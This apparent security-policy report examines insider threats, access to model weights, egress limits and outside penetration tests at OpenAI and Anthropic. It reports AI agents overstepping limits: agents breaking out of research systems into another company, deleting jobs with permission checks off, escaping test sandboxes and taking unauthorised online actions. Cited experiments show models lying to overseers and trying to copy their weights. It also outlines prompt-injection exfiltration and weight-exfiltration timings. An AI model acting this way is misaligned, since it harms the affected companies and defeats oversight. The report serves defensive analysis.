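Google and OpenAI have also tightened their vetting of staff and applicants, according to a 2024 Financial Times report cited in Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*. Some companies hire specialists for this work. Strider Technologies, for example, collects data on the methods that foreign agencies use, such as talent programmes with high salaries, and uses AI to flag people for closer screening. A flag is only a reason to ask questions, because many scientists have had innocent contact with a foreign university or grant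 scheme.

Need-to-know rules have been harder to introduce at OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

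Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". The company says AI would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Such records might have shown why an AI agent at Anthropic deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster.

AI removes one of the main limits on monitoring because it can read far more activity than a human team could. It will still raise false alarms, and someone has to decide what to do about the honest employees it flags. The records would also miss a secret that leaves in someone's memory or on a recorder behind a television. A dishonest administrator could also disable the monitoring. At Anthropic, one setting has already turned off both a filter and the log that would have revealed the problem, and an administrator could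 do the same on purpose.

If the goal is met, it will cover employees with access to systems that handle model weights, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded since May 2025. That exclusion matters a great deal for protecting weights, but neither criminal case involves weights. Ding took supercomputer designs, and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations. Anthropic could still lose both kinds of secrets if it extended ASL-3 to every insider, because the standard covers only the theft of weights.

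Anthropic also accepts some insider risk in return for accountability by letting staff read its unredacted safety roadmap. A spy among them can learn which security improvements the company is still working on.

### Background checks and foreign staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he is "90% sure" Chinese spies are already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the remark but no evidence for it. Coxon may have seen things that outsiders have not, but his claim is an opinion, and he was not a counter-intelligence officer.

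Coxon's claim of a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy implies only a small chance for each employee. At a company with 5,000 employees, it would be about one in 2,200, assuming the chances are equal and independent. That figure is not absurd for a company that several governments want to penetrate, but nobody has published evidence that it is right. The claim would also be true if the only spy held a junior sales job and posed no danger to the model weights.

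Some security professionals are just as confident. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Watt earns his living from such work, and he gave no basis for the number either.

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the aerospace industry. He says AI developers vet their staff very little, while defence contractors face strict rules on foreign nationals. Some officials in the Trump administration have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability.

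The best argument for paying attention to employees' foreign ties is that a government can put pressure on even loyal staff, for example by threatening their parents or refusing to let a relative leave the country. One security analyst told the Financial Times that people with ties to certain countries may be open to exploitation even if they don't want to harm their employer.

US law limits how companies can screen their staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most employers from discriminating by national origin. An immigration law also stops them from preferring citizens over many permanent residents and refugees. Both laws make exceptions for some jobs where government rules impose security or citizenship requirements. A developer can therefore ask everyone in a sensitive role about contacts with foreign governments, but a policy of rejecting applicants born in China would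 probably be illegal.

Aerospace-style rules would not have kept out either man, because US export controls on military technology generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, five years before OpenAI hired him. Ding became one in 2021, so the rules might have delayed his access at first, but they would no longer have applied to him when he started copying files in 2022.

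A citizens-only rule would have excluded both of them, along with a large part of the workforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A researcher whom an American company turns away may go to work for a Chinese competitor. Even if Coxon's estimate were right and every spy were a foreigner, a company that dismissed its 2,500 foreign employees would lose roughly a thousand innocent people for each spy it removed.

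Citizenship is also a poor guarantee of loyalty. Pistillo and colleagues list American officials who misused access to secret information, including Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both worked for agencies that vet their staff far more thoroughly than any AI company does.

Checks based on a person's role and conduct therefore seem better. Developers could require everyone who can reach the weights, wherever they were born, to disclose outside jobs and foreign-government contacts, and to go through the new check every six months that RAND recommends. Ding hid two outside roles, so he would have had to lie on the form. That lie would not have been hard to find, because he was pitching to investors under his own name.

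### AI agents as insiders

AI agents also count as possible insiders because they have authorised access. An agent that makes a mistake or pursues the wrong goal can leak or destroy things much as an employee could.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that US government agencies' insider programmes have not caught up with AI. Many of the rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software. In experiments, models have lied to their overseers, tried to gain access to restricted tools and attempted to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not behave this way in ordinary use. But OpenAI's agents were also being tested when they hacked a real AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

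The proposed safeguards for AI agents resemble those for human staff. A developer would test an agent in staged situations before giving it access, monitor it continuously, and limit the damage it could do if testing and monitoring failed. Testing an agent is in one way easier than vetting an engineer, because a company can put the same model through thousands of fake temptations and see how it responds. But if the tests miss a flaw, every copy of the model has it, and a developer may be running many copies.

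AI agents can also make a human spy more effective. Alfozan could allegedly ask OpenAI's internal tool to search calendars and message channels for him. An assistant that can read everything in the company will retrieve secrets for anyone allowed to use it, unless it is bound by the same need-to-know limits as the employee asking.

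## How are they reducing access to model weights and internal systems?

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both withdrew permissions from people and programs and restricted what could leave their networks. They have described this work only in general terms, and neither appears to have said how many people or accounts can still access its model weights.

### Why access keeps growing

AI research companies have good reasons to grant access to model weights and internal systems. Researchers who adapt a model or study its internals have to run programs that read the weights. When a training run crashes, the engineer on call may need to log in to the machines that hold the partly trained model. Serving customers requires copies of the weights on many servers, often in several companies' data centres.

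Withdrawing access is rarely urgent. Engineers quickly report missing permissions but may never notice extra ones, so permissions stay in place after people change teams or projects end. According to Brockman in *The Defender's Window*, AI makes old security gaps, including forgotten permissions, easier to find and exploit.

Programs need access to the weights too. One program loads them onto a server after a restart, another saves copies during training, and each logs in through an automated account. A good company closes an employee's account when the person leaves, but the password for a forgotten program can remain valid for years.

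AI agents add to the problem because they often work with the permissions of the employee who started them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that most staff using Claude Code, its programming tool, let it change code and run simple commands without asking each time. An agent that deleted computing jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster had been started by another agent, which, according to rud.is, was following old instructions to start its helpers with permission checks turned off. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented this.

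Permissions can also combine in ways nobody planned. Suppose an engineer cannot read the weights but can edit a script that runs under an account with access to them. She could add a line that copies the weights for her, even though she would not appear on a list of people with access. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses its models to search its own systems for such gaps, including excessive permissions and unintended connections.

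### Fewer copies and temporary permission

Deleting a copy of the weights is one of the simplest ways to reduce access, because it removes everyone's access to that copy at once. The company then has to prevent new copies. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' storage rules to block anyone from writing weights outside its security perimeter. It still needs copies inside the perimeter for research and customers, so someone has to track them and delete the old ones.

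A company can replace standing access to the remaining copies with permission that expires. If 200 people have standing access, a thief can use any of their accounts at any hour, a total of 33,600 account-hours a week. If each person needs access for only four hours a week, temporary permission cuts that total to 800, a reduction of about 98 per cent.

Expiry also limits the harm from a leaked password or key. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used credentials that had leaked online, among other weaknesses, to break out of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face. Credentials that expired within an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them. But an intruder who controls an employee's laptop can wait until the employee next gets permission, then use the same access.

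Two-party authorisation makes it harder for one employee to access model weights alone. Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must then approve the request, and access expires automatically after a limited time.

The rule works only if approvers read the requests carefully, and Anthropic has evidence from a similar check that they may not. Claude Code usually asks users to review a command before running it if they have not already allowed it. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought this was probably because almost all the commands people reviewed were harmless, so they had stopped being careful. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer and more serious, but an approver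 who has seen many legitimate requests might not read the next one closely either.

Human approval also does not suit programs, because a server that restarts overnight has to load its model without waiting for two people to approve it. A company can instead limit each automated account to one model and one set of machines, and require a second person to review any change to the program's code. In 2025, Anthropic introduced extra reviews and digital signatures for some code changes. It also used Claude to help review routine changes so that the new rules would not slow engineers down much.

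### Services that verify each other's identity

Many internal networks accept any request that comes from inside. If a storage service on such a network holds the weights, it sends them to any other machine on the network that requests them. A hacker who gets into any of those machines, even one unrelated to the model, can then request the weights too.

A company can give each service its own cryptographic credential and require two services to verify each other's identity before they exchange data. The service that stores the weights can then reject requests from all but the few services that need them. The company still has to keep the list of approved services short, because a hacker who takes over one of them can get anything that service can access.

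Shared services can undermine this separation. For example, an experimental system and the system that serves customers might download software from the same internal library. An attacker who breaks into the library from the experimental system may then be able to reach the customer system. Retiring the shared library closes that route, but each team then has to pay for and maintain its own.

### How long a model takes to leave

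Egress control works best for very large files. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a common speed for a data-centre connection, an attacker could copy out the whole file in about 27 minutes. With outbound traffic limited to 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days.

A thief can shorten that time by compressing the model. Engineers routinely cut the file to a quarter of its size by storing weights at four bits each instead of sixteen, often with little loss of quality. RAND advises assuming a tenfold reduction, which would leave 200 gigabytes. A thief can also use several channels at once, which helps if the company limits each connection rather than the total.

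The table shows how much these two methods help. Its last row uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which is 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits a second, less than half the speed of a dial-up modem.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model, 2 terabytes | Compressed to 200 gigabytes | Compressed, over ten separately limited channels |
|---|---|---|---|
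| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days | Just under 2 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years | About 10 weeks |

Customer traffic makes a low limit harder to impose. Suppose a developer's servers write a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 32 megabits a second of ordinary answers, so a total limit of 1 megabit a second would cut off nearly all customers. A thief who replaced every answer with a piece of the model could copy the full 2 terabytes in less than six days, but customers would notice immediately. Hiding the data in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about 19 months for the full model or two months for the compressed one.

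The developer can limit each server instead. If 200 servers share this work equally, each sends 20 kilobytes a second, and copying the full model through one of them would take more than three years. This protects well against a thief who controls a few servers but poorly against one who controls most of them. Separate equipment also has to enforce the limit, because a thief who controls a server could remove any limit set on the server itself.

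Some legitimate transfers are as large as the theft a company wants to prevent. A developer that runs its models in several clouds must copy the weights to each one, so it presumably has at least one route that routinely carries terabytes. That route needs its own approval rules, since a general limit on transfer speed would make it unusable.

Limiting how fast data can leave a company's systems helps prevent theft only if someone detects the theft in time. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected its limits to become low enough, over time, to make theft before detection very difficult. Its experience with other incidents suggests that detection can be slow. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest of Claude's break-ins during security tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. That would be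 plenty of time to copy out a compressed model at 1 megabit a second, although an alarm for unusual traffic might work much faster than the transcript reviews that eventually found those break-ins.

### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but not in the memory of a server that is running the model.

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside a protected area of the chip. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the protected area starts up, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the code loaded there and signs it with a key that outsiders can trace to the maker. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it sends the protected area the key to decrypt the weights. Administrators of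 the server containing the chip, the cloud provider's staff and a hacker who controls the operating system should see only encrypted data.

This could remove many people's access to the weights. But the people who approve programs and run the key server would become much more powerful, because an approved program that leaks the weights would pass every check. The developer would still need two-party authorisation for these people. Existing chips also fall short of the draft SL5 standard.

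In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models. It did not say whether this included encryption while a model is running or only better encryption of stored files.

### What Anthropic has changed

In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place, including its two-party rule, limits on outgoing data, and more than 100 other new controls. It described the data limits as preliminary and experimental, but they had already been useful because engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic also said it still had to resolve "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls and might eventually have to keep its weights on fully isolated networks.

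When Anthropic began its company-wide security push in April 2026, it still had standing access to remove, even though its two-party rule had been in place for almost a year. This is probably because the rule covered employees who requested the weights, while other people and programs had permanent access to the systems that held them. Someone who administers such a system may not need to request the weights.

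During the security push, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so engineers now have to request outgoing connections. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations and shared services.

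These are the right kinds of measures, and including automated accounts is especially welcome because human approval does little to control them. But Anthropic gave no figures for any of the measures, so its description would fit a cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 as well as a cut to 50.

In August, Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several configuration mistakes in its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the models run. Models had used these mistakes, though none had compromised a system outside the sandbox. A default block on outgoing traffic can fail in the same way if someone opens an exception for one experiment and forgets to close it.

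Anthropic's rules also don't automatically apply to its partners, such as the outside firm whose misconfigured test environment let Claude reach real systems. When outside testers use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, Anthropic now asks them to block internet access by default and to keep the model's access keys outside the test environment, where the model cannot steal them.

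### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI had promised strict access controls before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its earlier post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes giving research programs only the permissions they need and blocking unapproved outgoing connections. Yet by July 2026, some programs in its research clusters could use tools with internet access. The approved exceptions may have been too broad, or the policy may not have covered every system.

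After the break-in, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use similar tools. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. This was disruptive, but it meant that each research team had to meet the security requirements before getting its access back. Normally a security team has to show that a permission is dangerous before anyone agrees to remove it.

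By 18 August, OpenAI had removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and isolated riskier programs from the internet. It designed the new network controls so that a hacker who compromised one program or supporting service could not use it to reach the internet or other internal networks. A significant number of workloads for Astra, its most capable model at the time, had not yet moved to the new systems. OpenAI did not say how many accounts had lost standing privileges or whether any of those accounts could access model weights.

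OpenAI keeps most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, which makes it easy for engineers to reuse and fix each other's work but also lets them read about projects unrelated to their jobs. The Indian Express reports that the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred spies, but AI agents can now search it for them. Outsiders also reached the repository in July 2026.

OpenAI says its monorepo does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models, so someone who copied all of it would not have a working model. They might still learn valuable methods, since OpenAI says only that it keeps "much of" its most sensitive work elsewhere. They could also study the code for weaknesses in the systems that hold the weights.

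Permission to change code can be more dangerous than permission to read it. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources confirmed that the company has also restricted access to sensitive research documents, many of which it used to keep on GitHub and Slack.

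### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform, so they did not need an account on Anthropic's core systems. They then used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, according to The Next Web, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with the filters that block help with biological weapons turned off.

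Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and did not reach customer data or the company's core networks.

If the key had worked only for the models the contractors were supposed to use, the flaw in the platform would have exposed much less. A key that expired every day might also have helped, unless the contractors could have used the same flaw to get a new one.

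Ninety minutes is a good response time, but it counts only the time after someone told Anthropic. Without the tip, the contractors might have kept their access for much longer.

In the same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. Given the date and the route, this may have been the same incident, but Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed that.

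### What outsiders cannot check

The most important missing number is how many people and automated accounts can still reach the weights. Without it, outsiders cannot compare the companies' access controls with RAND's limits for SL3. A company could undercount in good faith by including only the people with direct permission. The count should also include administrators, cloud providers' staff and anyone who can change the code of a program that reads the weights.

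Outsiders also do not know how many copies of the weights exist, how much data can leave each hour, how long temporary permission lasts or how often approvers refuse requests. A year without refusals could mean that employees ask only when they need access or that nobody reads the requests, and an auditor would have to check a sample of requests to tell which.

The companies have good reason to keep some of this secret. A thief who knew the exact limit on outgoing data would know how slowly to work, and one who had a list of open exceptions would know where to start. Knowing that 60 people have access would help a thief much less, provided the company did not name them. Developers could publish that number every six months, along with the number of automated accounts, and let an outside auditor see the rest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already demand an outside audit of the company's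 risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

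## What do outside security testers find?

In 2026 two security start-ups tried to break into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached employees' accounts, internal messages and, at OpenAI, the main code repository. Neither reported reaching model weights.

### Testing a company and testing a model

AI developers use the term "red teaming" for three kinds of work. In an infrastructure test, hackers attack the company's networks, accounts and buildings. In a misuse test, people try to get a model to do something it should refuse, such as help with a weapon. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example how well it hacks. Only an infrastructure test shows directly whether someone could steal the model's weights.

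Misuse tests don't measure protection against theft, though their results are easily mistaken for evidence of it. Anthropic's automated red team, for example, attacks only the filters on biological-weapons questions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a comparison between this system and the bug bounties on those filters, covering 20 April to 11 September. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

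The comparison covered Anthropic's filters but not its servers, so it doesn't show that the servers held up well, although someone who reads only "red team" and "bug bounty" might think it does. Even for the filters, the attacker's success means the defence failed. The result is still useful because Anthropic can fix the holes before a customer with a similar tool finds them.

The word "security" can be just as misleading. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* covers tests the two companies ran on each other's models, with results published in August 2025. The companies checked whether the models would help plan attacks, make things up or give in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and neither company tried to enter the other's network.

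Capability evaluations mostly show how good an attacker's tools are becoming. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved their scores on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking puzzles) from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. A year later, its GPT-6 Cyber model had helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown, according to company figures in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

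Misuse tests and infrastructure tests overlap when an AI agent has access to secrets. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might then send out confidential files. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, pays for attacks like this if they work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The programme excludes jailbreaks, and flaws that give someone unauthorised access belong in a separate Security Bug Bounty.

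### What a hired team does

A full infrastructure test starts with a written agreement on what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone and what counts as success. The testers then look for a way in, perhaps through a forgotten server, a fake email or an unlocked door. Once inside, they gain more permissions and try to reach a target, such as a dummy file stored next to the model weights. Usually only a few managers know about the exercise, so the company also learns whether its security staff notice. Afterwards the testers report what they found and may come back to check the fixes.

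Testers cannot legally bribe an engineer or threaten her family, but a company can give them inside access from the start. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes testing by an outside team that has source code and employee credentials. This shows how much damage a corrupt employee could do.

One of the three outside firms OpenAI has named is SpecterOps, which specialises in simulated attacks. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI announced that SpecterOps was continuously testing its corporate, cloud and production systems, which cover office computers, rented computing and the services customers use. OpenAI did not mention buildings or training clusters, although SpecterOps may test those too.

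The announcement included no findings, and companies almost never publish the results of such tests. Publishing a weakness that hasn't been fixed would help attackers, and disclosing one that has been fixed may still embarrass the company. But a company could safely say how long the testers had, what access they started with, whether they reached their target and how quickly anyone noticed them.

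OpenAI announced its work with Cathedral Systems on 2 November 2026. Cathedral's researchers will look for weaknesses and test OpenAI's fixes. The work was still in preparation in early November, and OpenAI had published no results, according to Volny's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026).

Four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI said it would also work with Hacktron AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the firm will focus on connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services. Hacktron's researchers had shown in July why those connections needed attention.

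Anthropic let a METR researcher attack its internal monitoring for three weeks. Anthropic also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. Neither exercise fully tests whether an outsider could break in and copy the weights. Google and Meta have run public bug bounties for more than a decade, but a bounty does not show what a hired team has tried. Any developer, including xAI, could hire such a team without announcing it.

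### Hacktron at OpenAI

Three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI on 25 July 2026, working under its bug bounty, though OpenAI had not hired them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, they took over some employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and used them to reach the company's private code. They proposed a harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped. They say they did not study or download any of the code.

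The operation took less than three days and cost under $3,000 in fees for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). That figure excludes the researchers' pay. They used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic provides to approved security researchers, so an ordinary criminal might have needed more time or another model.

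Researchers first broke into OpenAI's community forum, which runs on another company's software, and then found a flaw in OpenAI's login system. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid them $6,500. The payment covered only the login flaw because the forum was outside the bounty's scope, though a real attacker could have targeted both.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a message that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's vulnerabilities, according to the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). He later apologised. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said the break-in could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack, its staff messaging service.

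OpenAI publicly thanked the researchers and told Reuters it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks, but it did not describe those steps.

Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In September his team reported a flaw that exposed a user's whole ChatGPT history to anyone who had already compromised the user's device. Wardle told the New York Times that the report stalled in the bug bounty program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

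OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes all such reports seriously and acted immediately on the flaws researchers raised. The 14-hour repair partly supports his claim. But if Wardle is right, OpenAI acted quickly only once a report had reached the right person, and a researcher without friends at the company might have waited much longer.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

In early October 2026, Cathedral, a startup founded months earlier by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the work authorised testing, because Anthropic has a programme that invites outside researchers to look for flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules.

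Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

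Cathedral's human researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The firm then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. This does not show that the agents were better than the people, because their targets were different and may have been easier.

Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It turned off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same route.

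Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. A senior Trump administration official thought that if a new company could gain this access, China would probably not find it much harder. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said the whole industry struggles with this.

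Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, including to three federal agencies, so it has a commercial interest in the findings sounding alarming. But Anthropic itself accepts that outsiders got into several internal systems, which is enough to show a real weakness.

A real intruder has used this kind of access. In 2023 someone hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Such channels may be more useful than encrypted model weights to a thief who wants research methods.

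### What a bug bounty pays for

A bug bounty lets a company use the skills of thousands of outsiders while paying only those who find something. The company publishes a list of systems people may test and the rules for testing them. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, staff try to reproduce it, and the company pays according to how much harm the flaw could have done.

OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It had paid for 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about 12 a month, but the count does not measure their severity.

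OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to about $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The base reward for an ordinary critical flaw is now up to $30,000.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how the bonuses work. OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature, by 1.15 if the report is very good, and by a further amount for researchers with a long record in the programme. The maximum works out as follows if that last multiplier is also 1.15:

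$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI gives this figure as an example reward for finding a flaw that exposes other people's conversations, but has not said that it has paid anyone that much. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the example reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. OpenAI will top up rewards that it paid in the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron received its $6,500 before that period.

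OpenAI's new maximum reward falls between Apple's and Google's. In October 2025, Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, for a chain of flaws that could take over a device the way commercial spyware does. That same month, Google offered up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products. The comparison with Apple is a little unfair to OpenAI, because an iPhone flaw can expose hundreds of millions of people. Still, Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's earlier rewards as rather low compared with its competitors', and Wardle thought the same about his $500.

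Money is only part of what attracts researchers. Hacktron's three researchers had perhaps $3,500 left to share after paying for Claude, but the break-in brought them international publicity and a partnership with OpenAI. Higher rewards probably matter more to people without a security company to advertise.

Bounties may attract more bad reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable submissions, some written with AI. OpenAI's 15 per cent bonus for a good report gives researchers a reason to prove a flaw is real before they submit it.

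A bounty is a poor way to test whether someone could steal model weights. Researchers normally have to stop once they have proved a flaw, and they may earn nothing for a flaw in an excluded system. Someone who found a route to the weights could also probably sell it for more than $171,925, since even a crime syndicate has up to $1 million to spend on one operation on RAND's scale. The bounty therefore mainly motivates people who were already unlikely to sell to criminals.

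### The risks that testers bring

Outside testers need sensitive access, and they can make mistakes with it. The clearest examples are three incidents in which Claude reached real computer systems during outside hacking evaluations.

The misconfigured test environment and the instructions both contributed to the problem. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so when it reached real systems it may have taken them for part of the exercise. In one case the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

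Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and wrote rules for partners that test them with reduced safeguards. Apart from the default block on internet access, the main rules are:

- Check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to look for holes in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet access.
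- Make sure the task is solvable, because an agent that faces an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it.
- State what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end the exercise if it goes out of bounds.

These rules address what went wrong, and the one about instructions costs almost nothing. Blocking internet access by default would not have been enough in a fourth incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The evaluators would have had to rely on clear limits and live monitoring.

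Anthropic has resumed outside evaluations under the rules and follows them itself. It asked its partners to commit to them too, but did not say whether it inspects their environments or what happens to a partner that breaks a rule. Some inspection seems worthwhile, because the original problem was a configuration that nobody had checked properly.

Infrastructure testers pose a different risk because they learn where a company is weak. A spy who stole a testing firm's unpublished reports would have a list of weaknesses to try. These firms also receive powerful tools. Hacktron, for example, has access through its work with OpenAI to Daybreak Red, the tier of the Daybreak programme for work such as writing exploits.

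Testers who work for competing developers may also have conflicts of interest. Cathedral gained access to Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models in the autumn, and by early November it was preparing to work for OpenAI. There is no public evidence that it passed anything on. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for the outside evaluators the company embeds in its labs. The same rules would make sense for security testers.

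### What a test proves about a security level

A successful break-in proves that attackers could get into a particular system on a particular date. How strongly it suggests that the developer falls short of a given security level depends on what the attackers reached and how much effort they needed.

In July 2026, three people at Hacktron broke into OpenAI in less than three days and spent under $3,000 on model fees. That is within the range RAND gives for OC2, which is one capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. They reached code and staff accounts, so the break-in is stronger evidence about how well OpenAI protected its research methods than about how well it protected its weights. Level 2 protection should usually stop an attack of roughly this size. One successful attack is compatible with "usually", but it makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was comfortably above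 that level.

Cathedral's findings count against Anthropic mainly on RAND's SL3 requirement for suppliers. Cathedral failed to get through Anthropic's own software, but reached internal messages about advanced models through suppliers' software. The failure is mildly encouraging, though Cathedral tried for only a few days and a state hacker could spend longer.

Neither break-in shows whether the two companies have reached SL3 for their weights. Hacktron stopped soon after it got in, and Anthropic says it cut off Cathedral the same day it noticed the activity. Testing the weights' security would require a team with permission to keep going until it reached them or ran out of time.

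Passing such a test would prove less than failing it. If ten equally good teams each attacked once, independently, and all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a company facing that risk would withstand all ten attacks about one time in 20. Ruling out a chance above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 failed attacks in a row. At SL4, each attack would have to resemble a year-long operation by 100 people, and no company could pay for 300 of those.

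Companies can learn more from a few tests by checking each defence separately. A team that starts with an employee's laptop tests the access controls, and one that starts inside the protected system tests the limits on outgoing data. If both fail to get the model weights out, that is better evidence of security than two failed attempts to break in from outside, because the same defence may have stopped both teams.

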